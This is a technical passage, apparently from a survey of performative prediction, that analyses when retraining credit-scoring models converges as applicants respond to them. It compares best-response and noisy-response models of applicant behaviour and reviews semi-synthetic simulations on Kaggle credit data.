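Common credit-modelling losses have a milder form of this defect. With several features, neither squared error nor the loss used in logistic regression is strongly convex for an individual applicant. Modellers can restore strong convexity by penalising large weights, and a heavier penalty raises γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. A heavy enough penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so the model becomes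 stable by ignoring applicants' records.

These counterexamples show that no condition can simply be dropped from the theorem, but retraining can still succeed when a condition fails. Suppose the default rate is 30 percent for any prediction below one half and 20 percent for any prediction above it. The response jumps at one half, so no finite ε exists, but a lender who starts by predicting 0.7 moves to 0.2, then to 0.3, and stays there. The jump does no harm because every prediction after the first is below one half. To know whether a jump matters, a lender would need to know its size and location.

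### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

A stable rule can still be a poor one, as the lender stuck at 5 percent shows. Perdomo and colleagues limit the damage with a second bound. If L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit, then every stable point and every performatively optimal rule satisfy

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

In the coin example, suppose θ cannot exceed one half, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Then L is 1 and γ is 2, and the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2. The actual gap between 1/3 and 1/4 is about 0.08.

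The gap shrinks in proportion to ε, so a weak response helps the lender by making retraining converge and the result nearly optimal. Searching for the optimum directly is harder, because the performative risk can be concave instead of convex even when all the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, and the usual minimisation methods may then fail.

### Responses to predictions instead of parameters

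Applicants see only a score or an offer, not θ. Two models with very different parameters can give everyone the same score, and applicants then have no reason to behave differently under them. This is common with neural networks, whose losses are also generally not convex in their parameters.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure the change in a rule by the change in its predictions. Let f and f′ be the prediction functions of two models, and let ‖f − f′‖² be the average squared difference between their predictions over the original population. Their condition is

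χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε ‖f − f′‖².

The χ² divergence on the left sums (p′ − p)²/p over all kinds of applicant, where p and p′ are the probabilities of each kind under f and f′. Dividing by p gives great weight to increases in kinds that were rare under f. If the share of applicants with low utilisation rises from 50 to 60 percent, the divergence is 0.04. If it rises from 1 to 11 percent, the divergence is about 1.01, although the total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. The divergence is infinite if some kind of applicant appears under f′ but never under f, as happens in the move from 0.60 to 0.61. A cutoff that left the scores just below it empty could break the condition for the same reason.

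With this stricter distance, the loss needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction. Squared error meets this condition whatever model produces the prediction. Retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is the largest gradient with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of applicant can become than in the original population. The result assumes that blending two permitted models always gives another permitted model. Neural networks generally lack this property, so Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for them, in which the factor doubles and retraining is only guaranteed to get close to a stable model. They also show that with Wasserstein distance, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however small ε is, which is why they could not keep that distance.

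One example of a population response that meets the condition is *Resample-if-Rejected*. The lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant returns with features drawn at random from the original population. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 only if δ exceeds one half. The guarantee therefore covers only lenders who reject even their safest-looking applicants more than half the time. Random redrawing is also an odd model of gaming, since people who game a score change their features in the direction that helps them.

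Mofakhami and colleagues also acknowledge that people often react to the decisions that follow from a prediction, rather than to the prediction itself, but leave that case to later work. It is the usual case in lending. Where prices fall in steps, as Fannie Mae's fees do, the size of a change in someone's score is a poor guide to how much they care about it.

### Tighter limits and looser conditions since 2024

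Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that ordinary retraining cannot converge faster than the rate εβ/γ in the worst case. They also removed the constant C from the prediction-based condition by measuring the difference between models in another way. A lender can do slightly better by fitting each new model to the average of the last two datasets. When C is close to 1, this method converges as long as the prediction-based factor is below about 1.155, whereas ordinary retraining needs it to be below 1.

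Beyond that threshold, finding a stable point can be hard for any method, including retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a task that computer scientists think probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and a population that shifts linearly with the rule. But it is a worst-case result about models with many parameters. A lender who had to choose only one number, and whose applicants responded continuously, could close in on a stable value by trying a rule, checking whether the best value for the resulting data was higher or lower, and halving the remaining range each time.

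*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) loosens the condition for populations in which some people never respond to the rule, so retraining can converge even when a small minority games a score strongly. If at least a share α of the population never responds, retraining converges when ε, the sensitivity of the people who do respond, is below γ/((1 − α)β). In the lending example with ε = 1.2, losses rose without limit. If only a fifth of borrowers react to the price and the rest always cause losses of 1 percent, the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.24 and retraining settles at about 1.32 percent.

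The most radical proposal, in Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), makes no assumption about the response. The lender chooses at random from a list of models, and the list is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole list produces. Farina and Perdomo show that the models from many rounds of retraining form such a list if each round uses all the data collected so far, not just the latest batch. In the example with a jump at one half, a lender who starts at 0 and retrains in this way predicts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching the optimal value of one half.

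In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models the lender has to try, which matters where new models take years to reach the market. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the lender can average the parameters of the models on the list to get a single stable model. At exactly 1, this requires the parameters to have a bounded range. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) still uses the older condition for single models, assuming a factor below 1 in its analysis of retraining with continuous parameters.

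Farina and Perdomo motivate their approach by arguing that the usual restrictions on the response are "patently false in practice" because decision-makers often act on thresholds. Their examples come from medicine, education and online search. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. But, as with the spike of scores at 740, a jump under one rule need not make D(θ) jump when the rule changes. If 1 percent of students have predictions between 0.60 and 0.61, moving the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the treatment of only those students, and the distribution of outcomes moves by at most 0.01. The example with a jump at one half is different because everybody has the same prediction, so they all cross the threshold together.

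Randomising is also better suited to settings where people respond after the prediction. Farina and Perdomo assume that people respond to the particular model the institution has drawn, which is reasonable for a student who receives extra help after a prediction. But an applicant who pays down a card before applying for a loan doesn't know which model the lender will draw, and so would respond to the whole list of models.

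## What fully informed applicants would do at a cutoff

A bound on sensitivity does not explain why applicants respond to a scoring rule. Strategic classification usually explains this with the best-response model, in which every applicant knows the rule exactly and makes whatever change benefits them most after accounting for effort and expense. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that this model works poorly wherever a lender uses a cutoff. They propose a replacement in which applicants make small mistakes about the rule.

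### A gap and a spike

Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose feature x is at least θ. Let f(x) be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, let b be what acceptance is worth to the applicant, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing the feature from x to x′. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

b·f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Applicants who already qualify gain nothing by changing their score. For anyone else, a change that falls short of the cutoff θ has a cost but no benefit, and going past θ costs more than reaching it without adding any benefit. These applicants therefore either stay put or move exactly to θ, and they move if the cost is less than the benefit b of qualifying.

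Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly over that range before anyone responds, and the cutoff is 0.60. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility and each 0.01 of change subtracts 0.1, so the furthest worthwhile move is 0.10. Everyone between 0.50 and 0.60 moves to 0.60. A histogram of the result is flat up to 0.50 and empty from there to 0.60. It has a spike at 0.60 containing 10 percent of all applicants and is flat again above that.

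Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the cost of changing a score rises with the distance moved and the original distribution is continuous, the distribution either stays the same or becomes discontinuous. The discontinuity arises because the decision is all-or-nothing, so an applicant who ends at 0.599 gets no more than one who ends at 0.2. If the price of a loan fell smoothly as the score rose, applicants would have no single point to aim for.

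If moving is harder for some applicants than for others, different people move, but they still stop at the cutoff. Suppose half the applicants are willing to move at most 0.05 and the other half at most 0.15. Then the range from 0.55 to 0.60 is empty, the range from 0.45 to 0.55 is half full, and the spike still holds 10 percent of applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that an empty region must remain below the cutoff. This is true as long as there is some distance that everyone is willing to move. If some people are willing to move hardly at all, the region is thinned out rather than empty, though the spike remains.

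Letting applicants settle for a nearly best choice doesn't help either. Suppose they accept any choice within 0.2 of the best. They may then overshoot the cutoff by up to 0.02, which spreads the spike over 0.60 to 0.62. An applicant at 0.51 would gain only 0.1 by moving, so staying is good enough. But an applicant at 0.58 would gain 0.8 by moving to the cutoff and would lose all of that by stopping short. The stretch from 0.52 to 0.60 therefore stays empty.

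Jagadeesan and colleagues consider the pattern unrealistic. They cite distributions of FICO scores, exam marks and restaurant ratings in which it doesn't appear, and a field experiment in Kenya in which people's responses were noisy.

### Raising the cutoff by 0.01

A spike is a sharp discontinuity under one rule. We can see what it implies when the rule changes by raising the cutoff in the example from 0.60 to 0.61 and following each group of applicants.

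| Original feature | Position with cutoff 0.60 | Position with cutoff 0.61 | Share of applicants | Average distance between the two | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.60 | Original | 1% | 0.095 | 0.00095 |
| 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 9% | 0.010 | 0.00090 |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | Original | 0.61 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| All others | Original | Original | 89% | 0 | 0 |

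The last column adds up to 0.0019, and no other way of rearranging the first population into the second requires less movement, so this is the Wasserstein distance. Half of it comes from the 1 percent of applicants for whom 0.61 is just too far and who give up. For a step of size s up to 0.10, the distance is 0.2s − s² as long as the cutoff is not near either end of the range. The distance never exceeds 0.2 times the step, and the distribution map is therefore ε-sensitive with ε = 0.2. (Mathematicians call such a map Lipschitz with constant 0.2.)

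Total variation distance, by contrast, does not shrink to zero as the step gets smaller. The event "the feature is at least 0.60 but below 0.61" has probability 0.11 under the old cutoff, which is the spike plus the 1 percent of applicants just above it, and probability 0 under the new cutoff. The total variation distance is 0.11, and for a smaller step s it is 0.10 + s, because a tenth of the population moves from one exact value to another however small the step.

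The best-response model can therefore satisfy Perdomo and colleagues' condition on the population despite the spike, but it doesn't always. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example in which applicants are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but moving from x up to x′ lowers an applicant's utility by x′² − x². Acceptance raises it by 1. At a cutoff of 1, moving to the cutoff lowers utility by 1 − x², which is never more than 1, so the whole population gathers there. If the cutoff rises to 1.01, everyone who started below about 0.14 returns to their original position. The Wasserstein distance between the two populations is about 0.14, or 14 times the rise in the cutoff. For a rise of 0.0001, the distance is about 141 times the rise. This ratio grows without limit as the rise shrinks, so no finite ε is large enough.

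The published example restricts cutoffs to between 0 and 1, where the map is in fact ε-sensitive with ε = 1. The proof compares a cutoff of 1 with one slightly above it, so the example needs a wider range. With that correction, the example shows how a fully informed population can respond too sharply. The squares of numbers near zero hardly differ, so the applicants at the bottom all face nearly the same cost, and a tiny rise in the cutoff makes many of them give up at once.

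### No stable point when some people never respond

In the first example ε is only 0.2, but that alone doesn't guarantee that retraining converges, because the convergence theorem also needs a smooth and strongly convex loss. A lender with a cutoff may instead count wrong decisions, meaning loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. This loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex, since it is flat while the cutoff moves across an empty gap and jumps when the cutoff crosses a spike.

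Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying equals their original x, and gaming doesn't change it. Without gaming, the cutoff with the fewest errors is 0.50, because people above it are more likely than not to repay. If everyone best-responds, any cutoff from 0.55 to 0.60 is stable. At 0.60, for instance, the people in the spike started between 0.50 and 0.60, and 55 percent of them will repay, so the lender wants to keep them. Lowering the cutoff into the gap would not admit anyone new.

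Suppose that a randomly chosen 10 percent of applicants never respond to the cutoff. When it is at 0.60, they are the only people between 0.50 and 0.60, and most of them would repay, so retraining lowers the cutoff to 0.50. Other applicants with scores as low as 0.40 then move up to 0.50. Only 45 percent of that group will repay, so the next model puts the cutoff just above 0.50. If the lender adjusts in steps of 0.01, the cutoff climbs from 0.50 to 0.55, drops back to 0.50 and starts climbing again.

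Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this happens for any share of non-responders strictly between 0 and 100 percent, when there is a single feature and the chance of repayment rises with it. No stable point exists, even if it only has to do better than nearby cutoffs. A smaller share of non-responders doesn't shrink the cycle. With 1 percent instead of 10, the cutoff still swings between 0.50 and about 0.55.

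The non-responders reduce the sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.18, so a weak response in Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a stable point for a lender whose loss is the number of errors. *Partially Performative Prediction* found, by contrast, that people who never respond help retraining converge. The two results are compatible because that paper assumes a strongly convex loss, whereas here a few people in an otherwise empty gap can move the best cutoff across the gap's whole width.

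### Aggregate smoothness

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for a condition on the population that would guarantee a stable point even when the lender counts errors. Their condition, *aggregate smoothness*, concerns E(θ, θ′), the share of wrong decisions that a rule θ′ would make on the population that rule θ has produced. It requires the slope of E with respect to θ′ to exist everywhere and to change continuously with both θ and θ′.

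A spike breaks this condition because E jumps as θ′ passes it. A population that changes abruptly when θ changes can break it too. With a single feature, the condition holds if the distribution has a density (no spikes), the density is continuous along the feature, and its height at any given value of the feature changes continuously with the rule. The condition therefore covers both smoothness under one rule and smoothness from rule to rule, which the 740 cutoff was used to separate.

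Any population with this property has at least one *locally stable* rule, meaning that the slope of E is zero there or no small adjustment reduces errors on the data the rule produces. The proof considers a lender who adjusts each rule slightly in the direction the data recommend. Aggregate smoothness makes the adjusted rule a continuous function of the original one. If the permitted rules form a bounded range without holes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one rule unchanged. Adding people who never respond preserves aggregate smoothness as long as the original population is itself smooth, so a locally stable rule exists even if some people don't game. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will find such a rule.

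### The noisy-response model

Jagadeesan and colleagues obtain this smoothness from individual behaviour by assuming that each applicant best-responds to a slightly wrong rule. The true cutoff is θ, but an applicant believes it is θ + η, with η drawn independently for each person from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The applicant then weighs benefit against cost as before. The error can represent poor information, a misunderstood explanation or imperfect control over one's own credit file. The researchers add it to the target rather than the result so that nobody spends more than acceptance is worth.

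In this example, σ = 0.05, the true cutoff is 0.60 and an applicant starts at 0.55. If she believes the cutoff is 0.63, she moves there and is accepted, 0.03 above the true cutoff. If she believes it is 0.57, she moves to 0.57 and is rejected. If she believes it is 0.54, she does nothing because she thinks she already qualifies, and if she believes it is 0.66, she gives up. The table shows how many applicants end up near each value, relative to the number there before anyone responded.

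| Final value of the feature | Fully informed applicants | Noisy response, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | Spike | 1.32 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The gap has become a shallow dip, and the spike has become a broad hump that peaks slightly above the cutoff. With σ = 0.20, the dip and the hump shrink to about 3 percent of the original density. They would be hard to see in a histogram, even though about a tenth of applicants still change their features.

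The population also changes smoothly as the rule changes. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the populations under two rules is at most 1/(2σ) times the distance between the rules. Raising the true cutoff shifts the whole bell curve of perceived cutoffs by the same amount, and two bell curves of width σ a distance s apart differ by at most s/(2σ) in total variation. Applicants convert perceived cutoffs into actions in the same way under both rules, which cannot increase the difference. With σ = 0.05, raising the cutoff by 0.001 changes the population by at most 0.01, compared with 0.101 when applicants are fully informed. The bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero and the applicants' errors disappear.

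Retraining is much more stable in the lending example. A lender who counts errors and starts with a cutoff of 0.50 moves to 0.525 and settles at about 0.530. If 10 percent of applicants never respond, the stable cutoff falls only to 0.528. Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulation with 100,000 people. A small share of non-responders caused large swings under best response, and noise greatly reduced the swings.

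For smooth and strongly convex losses, they add that the total variation bound implies convergence. The convergence theorem needs a Wasserstein bound, though, and getting one from theirs means multiplying by the width of the feature's range. If that width is 1 and β equals γ, the theorem applies only when σ exceeds 0.5, and a typical applicant is then wrong about the cutoff by a large part of the whole range. The bound is also far from tight. In the lending example, ε is at most 0.2 with or without noise, because a noisy population is an average of fully informed populations facing slightly different cutoffs. Noise matters there because it removes the spike that causes problems for a lender who counts errors.

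### Social burden

The choice of model also affects how high a lender sets the cutoff, and so how much applicants must spend. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to good applicants *social burden*. It is the average cost that people who would repay must bear to be accepted, counted whether or not they actually make the effort:

Burden(θ) = E[lowest cost of reaching acceptance under θ, given that the person would repay].

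Milli and colleagues prove that raising a cutoff never lowers this burden. As the cutoff rises, the lender's accuracy, measured after people have responded, increases up to a point and then falls. The most accurate cutoff is at or above the one that would be best without gaming, and between those two cutoffs, more accuracy for the lender means a higher burden. The researchers conclude that a lender should weigh accuracy against this burden instead of just choosing the most accurate cutoff.

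In the example, that cutoff is 0.60 when applicants are fully informed. Everyone who started at 0.50 or above then gets in, as if nobody gamed and the cutoff were 0.50. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves a more general version of this, in which a lender who knows how far each person can raise their score can shift the rule without losing accuracy. The paper also points out that this result leaves out the money or effort applicants spend. With acceptance worth 1, the social burden is 0.42 at a cutoff of 0.50 and 0.72 at 0.60. The lender makes the same decisions, but good applicants who started between 0.50 and 0.60 now have to spend money or effort to be accepted.

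Jagadeesan and colleagues show that best response leads to the highest optimal cutoff, and therefore the highest social burden, of any model in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cutoff never causes an accepted applicant to be rejected. In the example, nobody who starts below 0.50 will reach 0.60, whatever they believe about the rule, because that would mean spending more than acceptance is worth. Raising the cutoff above 0.60 would therefore exclude no more bad risks but could exclude good ones. If some good applicants fail to reach 0.60, the lender does better with a lower cutoff.

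With noise of σ = 0.05, the most accurate cutoff is about 0.53 and the burden falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The burden falls because the lender chooses a lower cutoff, not because a given cutoff becomes easier to meet. The lender lowers it because many good applicants would otherwise aim too low or give up.

Jagadeesan and colleagues make this argument partly on moral grounds, holding that a lender choosing among several plausible models should not pick the one that is worst for applicants. That is a reason for caution about best response, but it doesn't show which model is true. If applicants are fully informed, a cutoff of 0.53 admits everyone who started above 0.43. Those who started between 0.43 and 0.50 make up 7 percent of all applicants and have, on average, a 46.5 percent chance of repaying. If instead nobody games, a cutoff of 0.60 rejects the tenth of applicants between 0.50 and 0.60,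 most of whom would have repaid. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls these two mistakes under-defence and over-defence.

### Are applicants' mistakes really noise?

One can object that the noise was added because it makes the distribution map smooth. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that they first listed properties a model should have, including aggregate smoothness, and then looked for a model that had them. A survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), likewise describes these properties as ones that "ensure algorithm stability". A smooth distribution map is therefore an assumption of the noisy-response model and is no evidence that real populations respond smoothly.

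The best defence is that exact best response is also an assumption, and a less plausible one. Milli and colleagues used it but conceded that people are unlikely to behave that way. Jagadeesan and colleagues also borrow an argument from smoothed analysis, a method in computer science that explains why some algorithms work well in practice despite terrible worst cases. Those worst cases disappear when the inputs are slightly perturbed. Similarly, if a conclusion holds only when every applicant hits the cutoff exactly, it probably won't hold for real applicants.

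They also suggest that a lender could measure σ by asking a sample of applicants where they think the cutoff is, but their guarantee for this is weak. If the lender uses one feature and estimates σ as 0.05 when it is really 0.06, the guarantee is only that the resulting cutoff adds at most 66 percentage points to the error rate. Lowering that limit to 5 points would require an estimate within about an eighth of one percent of the true value.

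A more serious problem is that people may make the same mistake. Independent errors smooth the distribution because applicants then aim for different scores. If everyone believes the cutoff is 0.62, the population has a spike at 0.62 and a gap below it, just as sharp as before. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies a version of this in which people misjudge how much each feature counts. Applicants who can reach the boundary they perceive move there instead of to the true one.

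With several features, such a shared mistake can be hard to detect. Suppose a score gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two features and the cutoff is 0.60, but all applicants think the weights are equal. They stop raising their features when the plain average reaches 0.60. An applicant who stops at 0.4 and 0.8 has a true score of 0.52, while one who stops at 0.8 and 0.4 has a true score of 0.68. The features pile up along a line, but a histogram of true scores may look smooth.

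Ebrahimi and colleagues tested for shared mistakes with 100 participants in the United States. Each participant advised a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the CV and the cover letter, and saw an accurate bar chart of how much each part counted. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found the best division, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With unequal weights, people gave the most important part too little time, by 2.1 hours on average when there were two parts and 4.1 hours when there were four, which is evidence against errors averaging out to zero. But participants also varied, and a few put all ten hours into the most important part. The task had no cutoff and no loan, so it cannot show how widely borrowers' targets would scatter.

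More realistic psychology does not necessarily remove the spike. Lv and colleagues draw on prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and exaggerate small probabilities. If every applicant in the lending example weighed costs twice as heavily, the furthest worthwhile move would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The spike would be half as large but still at 0.60. It would smooth out only if applicants differed in where they end up, not just in whether they move. Gradual adjustment could also smooth it, since some applicants would still be partway through their move. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) lists step-by-step adjustment and planning for future rewards among the alternatives to best response.

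The noisy-response model also assumes that applicants are unaware of their own uncertainty. Even when σ is tiny, half of those who aim for the cutoff aim too low and are narrowly rejected. Someone who knew they might be slightly wrong would aim a little higher. With σ = 0.01, the lender's best cutoff is about 0.546 if applicants add no margin and about 0.578 if they all add 0.02. The distribution is smooth in both cases, so the model's conclusion about smoothness depends less on this assumption than its conclusion that social burden falls.

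Smoothness fails if some applicants know the cutoff exactly, as a borrower coached by a loan officer might. Suppose 10 percent of applicants are fully informed and the rest have noise of σ = 0.05. A spike containing 1 percent of the population returns at the cutoff, and the noisy-response model then has no stable point, just like the model it replaces. But the consequences are much milder, because retraining now cycles between about 0.53 and 0.54 instead of between 0.50 and 0.55, and the cycle shrinks towards nothing as the informed share falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of the noisy-response model's three creators, call the link between individual behaviour and the response of the whole population "a major open challenge" in their survey.

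## Simulated gaming on real credit data

Papers on performative prediction often include a credit-scoring experiment, but no lender or applicant takes part. The researchers fit a model to real credit records, alter the records using a formula that represents the applicants' response, refit the model to the altered records, and repeat. Several later papers reuse the design of Perdomo and colleagues, who call this setting "semi-synthetic" because the starting population comes from data, while the distribution map D(θ) is an assumption.

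### The Kaggle records

Simulations of gaming usually use *Give Me Some Credit*, a dataset published in 2011 by the data-science competition website Kaggle. Each record describes one borrower, with features such as age, monthly income and credit utilisation. The outcome is 1 if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, and 0 otherwise.

Perdomo and colleagues selected 18,357 of these records so that defaulters and non-defaulters were roughly balanced, with 45 percent in default. They used ten features, each rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The simulated applicants could change three of them: utilisation, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans.

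Utilisation is the feature Dana changed by paying early. Real-estate loans are a stranger choice, because paying off a mortgage takes a lot of money and probably affects a person's ability to repay other debts. The simulation keeps each person's recorded outcome no matter what they change, so it treats every change as gaming.

### A response that moves everyone equally

The lender in this simulation uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Applicants know the weights and want the total to be as low as possible. Changing a feature costs them the square of the distance moved, divided by 2ε. For a single feature x with weight θ, an applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

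−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

Setting the slope to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. With several features, the same formula applies to each one that applicants can change. A larger ε makes changes easier, so applicants make bigger ones.

Suppose the weight on utilisation is 0.5. With ε = 1, every applicant lowers their utilisation by half a standard deviation, including those who were already sure of a loan and those who have no hope of one. With ε = 0.01, everyone moves by 0.005 standard deviations. Perdomo and colleagues plot the lender's loss and accuracy round by round for ε = 80, at which the same weight would move everyone by 40 standard deviations. The formula allows utilisation and the number of loans to become negative.

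This response is smooth by construction. When the lender changes the weights, each applicant's features move by exactly ε times the change, so the Wasserstein distance between the populations before and after is at most ε times the change. Under any one rule, each feature's histogram keeps its original shape and shifts along the axis, so it has a spike or gap only if the original data had one.

If applicants cared only about passing a cutoff, they would instead produce the gap and spike of the best-response model. The proof of smoothness considers applicants one at a time, so it would no longer work. If the cutoff became slightly stricter, someone who had been only just willing to reach it would give up, and their features would return all the way to their original values. How sharply the population responded would depend on how many people were close to giving up.

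Early payment made low utilisation a weaker sign of safety because only some applicants paid early. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation also removes this usual harm from gaming, because it moves everyone equally. Applicants keep their places in the ranking, and the altered records contain as much information about default as the originals.

### Convergence and divergence

Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. In a reduced version with only two features, both changeable, a small ε led to a stable point close to the optimal rule, while a large ε made the weights oscillate. They also tried *repeated gradient descent*, in which the lender adjusts the weights by one small step per round instead of refitting the whole model. This method showed the same pattern but converged more slowly.

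A simplified case shows how the oscillation can arise. Suppose utilisation is the only feature, its correct weight is 0.5, 45 percent of applicants default and ε is 100. Everyone lowers their utilisation by 50 standard deviations, so a weight of 0.5 would now predict almost no defaults. Because the lender can adjust only the weight, the best fit is about 0.004, which brings the average prediction back to about 45 percent. Applicants have little reason to respond to such a small weight, so they lower their utilisation by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and the next fit returns the weight to about 0.5. With ε = 1, the weight instead settles near 0.48 within two rounds.

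Most scoring models also have an intercept, a constant added to everyone's total. A lender who could adjust it freely would get the same weight of 0.5 after the shift and a higher intercept that exactly cancels the shift. Applicants would then respond as before, and retraining would converge at any value of ε. Perdomo and colleagues' published loss penalises every parameter, including the intercept, so the lender can't adjust it freely. The divergence therefore depends on how they set up the lender's model as well as on how strongly applicants respond.

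The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, as the convergence theorem requires. Its strength, γ, is 1,000 divided by the number of records, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only if ε is below about 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues state in an appendix that, of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met this condition for full retraining, and none met the stricter condition for gradient descent. Applicants barely move at ε = 0.01. Retraining also converged at some larger values of ε, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, at least for this response.

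### Redrawing features after a rejection

Mofakhami and colleagues used the same data with their resample-if-rejected procedure, in which the chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus δ. A rejected applicant keeps their outcome and fixed features but takes the changeable features of another record chosen at random. The lender's model was a neural network with one hidden layer of six units.

The simulations used δ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The convergence guarantee for neural networks requires δ above about 0.67, and retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. It also converged with larger hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units. The guarantee does not cover 0.1 or 0.4, where retraining may or may not converge under the theory.

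A larger δ means more rejections but makes convergence easier. When δ is 0.9, every applicant's chance of rejection is between 90 and 100 percent, whatever the model predicts. Nearly everyone redraws their features, and the resulting population is almost the same under any model. When δ is 0.1, the chance ranges from 10 to 100 percent, so the model has much more influence over who redraws. In the runs that converge, then, applicants change a great deal, but the choice of model has little effect on how they change.

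Redrawing also affects the data very differently from an equal shift. Someone who will default may receive the utilisation of someone who won't, so the changeable features become largely noise. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that this is why the stable model relies less on those features. But their proof assumes that redrawing doesn't change how likely people with given features are to default, which isn't true when applicants keep their own outcomes.

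Khorsandi and colleagues reused this procedure to test whether fitting each model to several past datasets helps. They set δ to 0.55, ran 50 rounds of retraining and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured how much a model's loss changes when the population reacts to it. This change shrinks to zero as retraining approaches a stable point. Using the last two datasets instead of only the latest one nearly halved the change, especially in the early rounds. Adding more past data reduced it further, but by less each time. All the versions ended with nearly the same performative risk, although those using more past data sometimes did worse during retraining.

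### Inferring what changes cost

A lender could try to learn how applicants respond to a model instead of assuming it. In *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by comparing the population before and after a model comes into use. They assume that each applicant maximises benefit minus cost, and that the lender knows the benefit but must estimate the cost.

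Data from a few models are not enough to identify an arbitrary cost function, because they show only the changes people chose under those models. Bracale and colleagues therefore restrict the cost to a family of functions that includes squared distance. They then look for the function in that family that best explains how the first population turned into the second.

The researchers tested the method on the Kaggle records, letting applicants change only their utilisation. The simulated benefit was proportional to the square root of utilisation. As published, this formula makes the benefit rise with utilisation, although Dana gained by lowering hers. The method estimated the cost well from 200 records from before the response and 200 from after it. When the researchers gave it the wrong benefit function, such as a logarithm, it estimated the cost badly but still predicted the response accurately.

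This makes sense because many combinations of benefit and cost lead to the same behaviour. For example, if both double, every applicant makes the same choice. A lender who only wants to predict how features will change may not need to separate the two, but one who wants to know how much a rule costs applicants does. The predictions also became less accurate for models with larger weights than the one that generated the data, because applicants responding to those models moved into ranges with few records.

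In a second test, applicants could change their utilisation, debt-to-income ratio and monthly income. The benefit was linear and the cost quadratic, as in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, but the cost could differ between features. A lender using the method first observed how applicants responded to a series of randomly chosen models. It then came close to the accuracy of a lender who knew exactly how applicants would respond, and did so faster than with repeated gradient descent.

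In both tests, the applicants maximised a benefit minus a cost of the form the method assumes, and nothing else changed between the two populations. With real data, if a recession occurred between the two samples, the method would attribute its effects to gaming. The method also relies on the slope of the benefit at the point each applicant chooses. An all-or-nothing benefit has no slope at the cutoff, which is where a fully informed applicant would stop.

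### Preparing for a worse population

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, consider a lender with limited data that it doesn't fully trust. In each round, the lender fits a model to a version of the latest records altered to raise the loss, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. The simulation uses the Kaggle data with three changeable features, and borrowers respond as in Perdomo and colleagues, changing those features from x to x − εθ.

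Retraining converged within 20 rounds at ε = 1, 10, 60 and 100. It took two or three rounds at 1 and 10, and oscillated more at 60 and 100. A gradient descent version was less stable, and at ε = 100 its weights kept moving within a limited region. The convergence plots cover only the robust methods, so they don't show whether ordinary retraining would have failed under the same settings.

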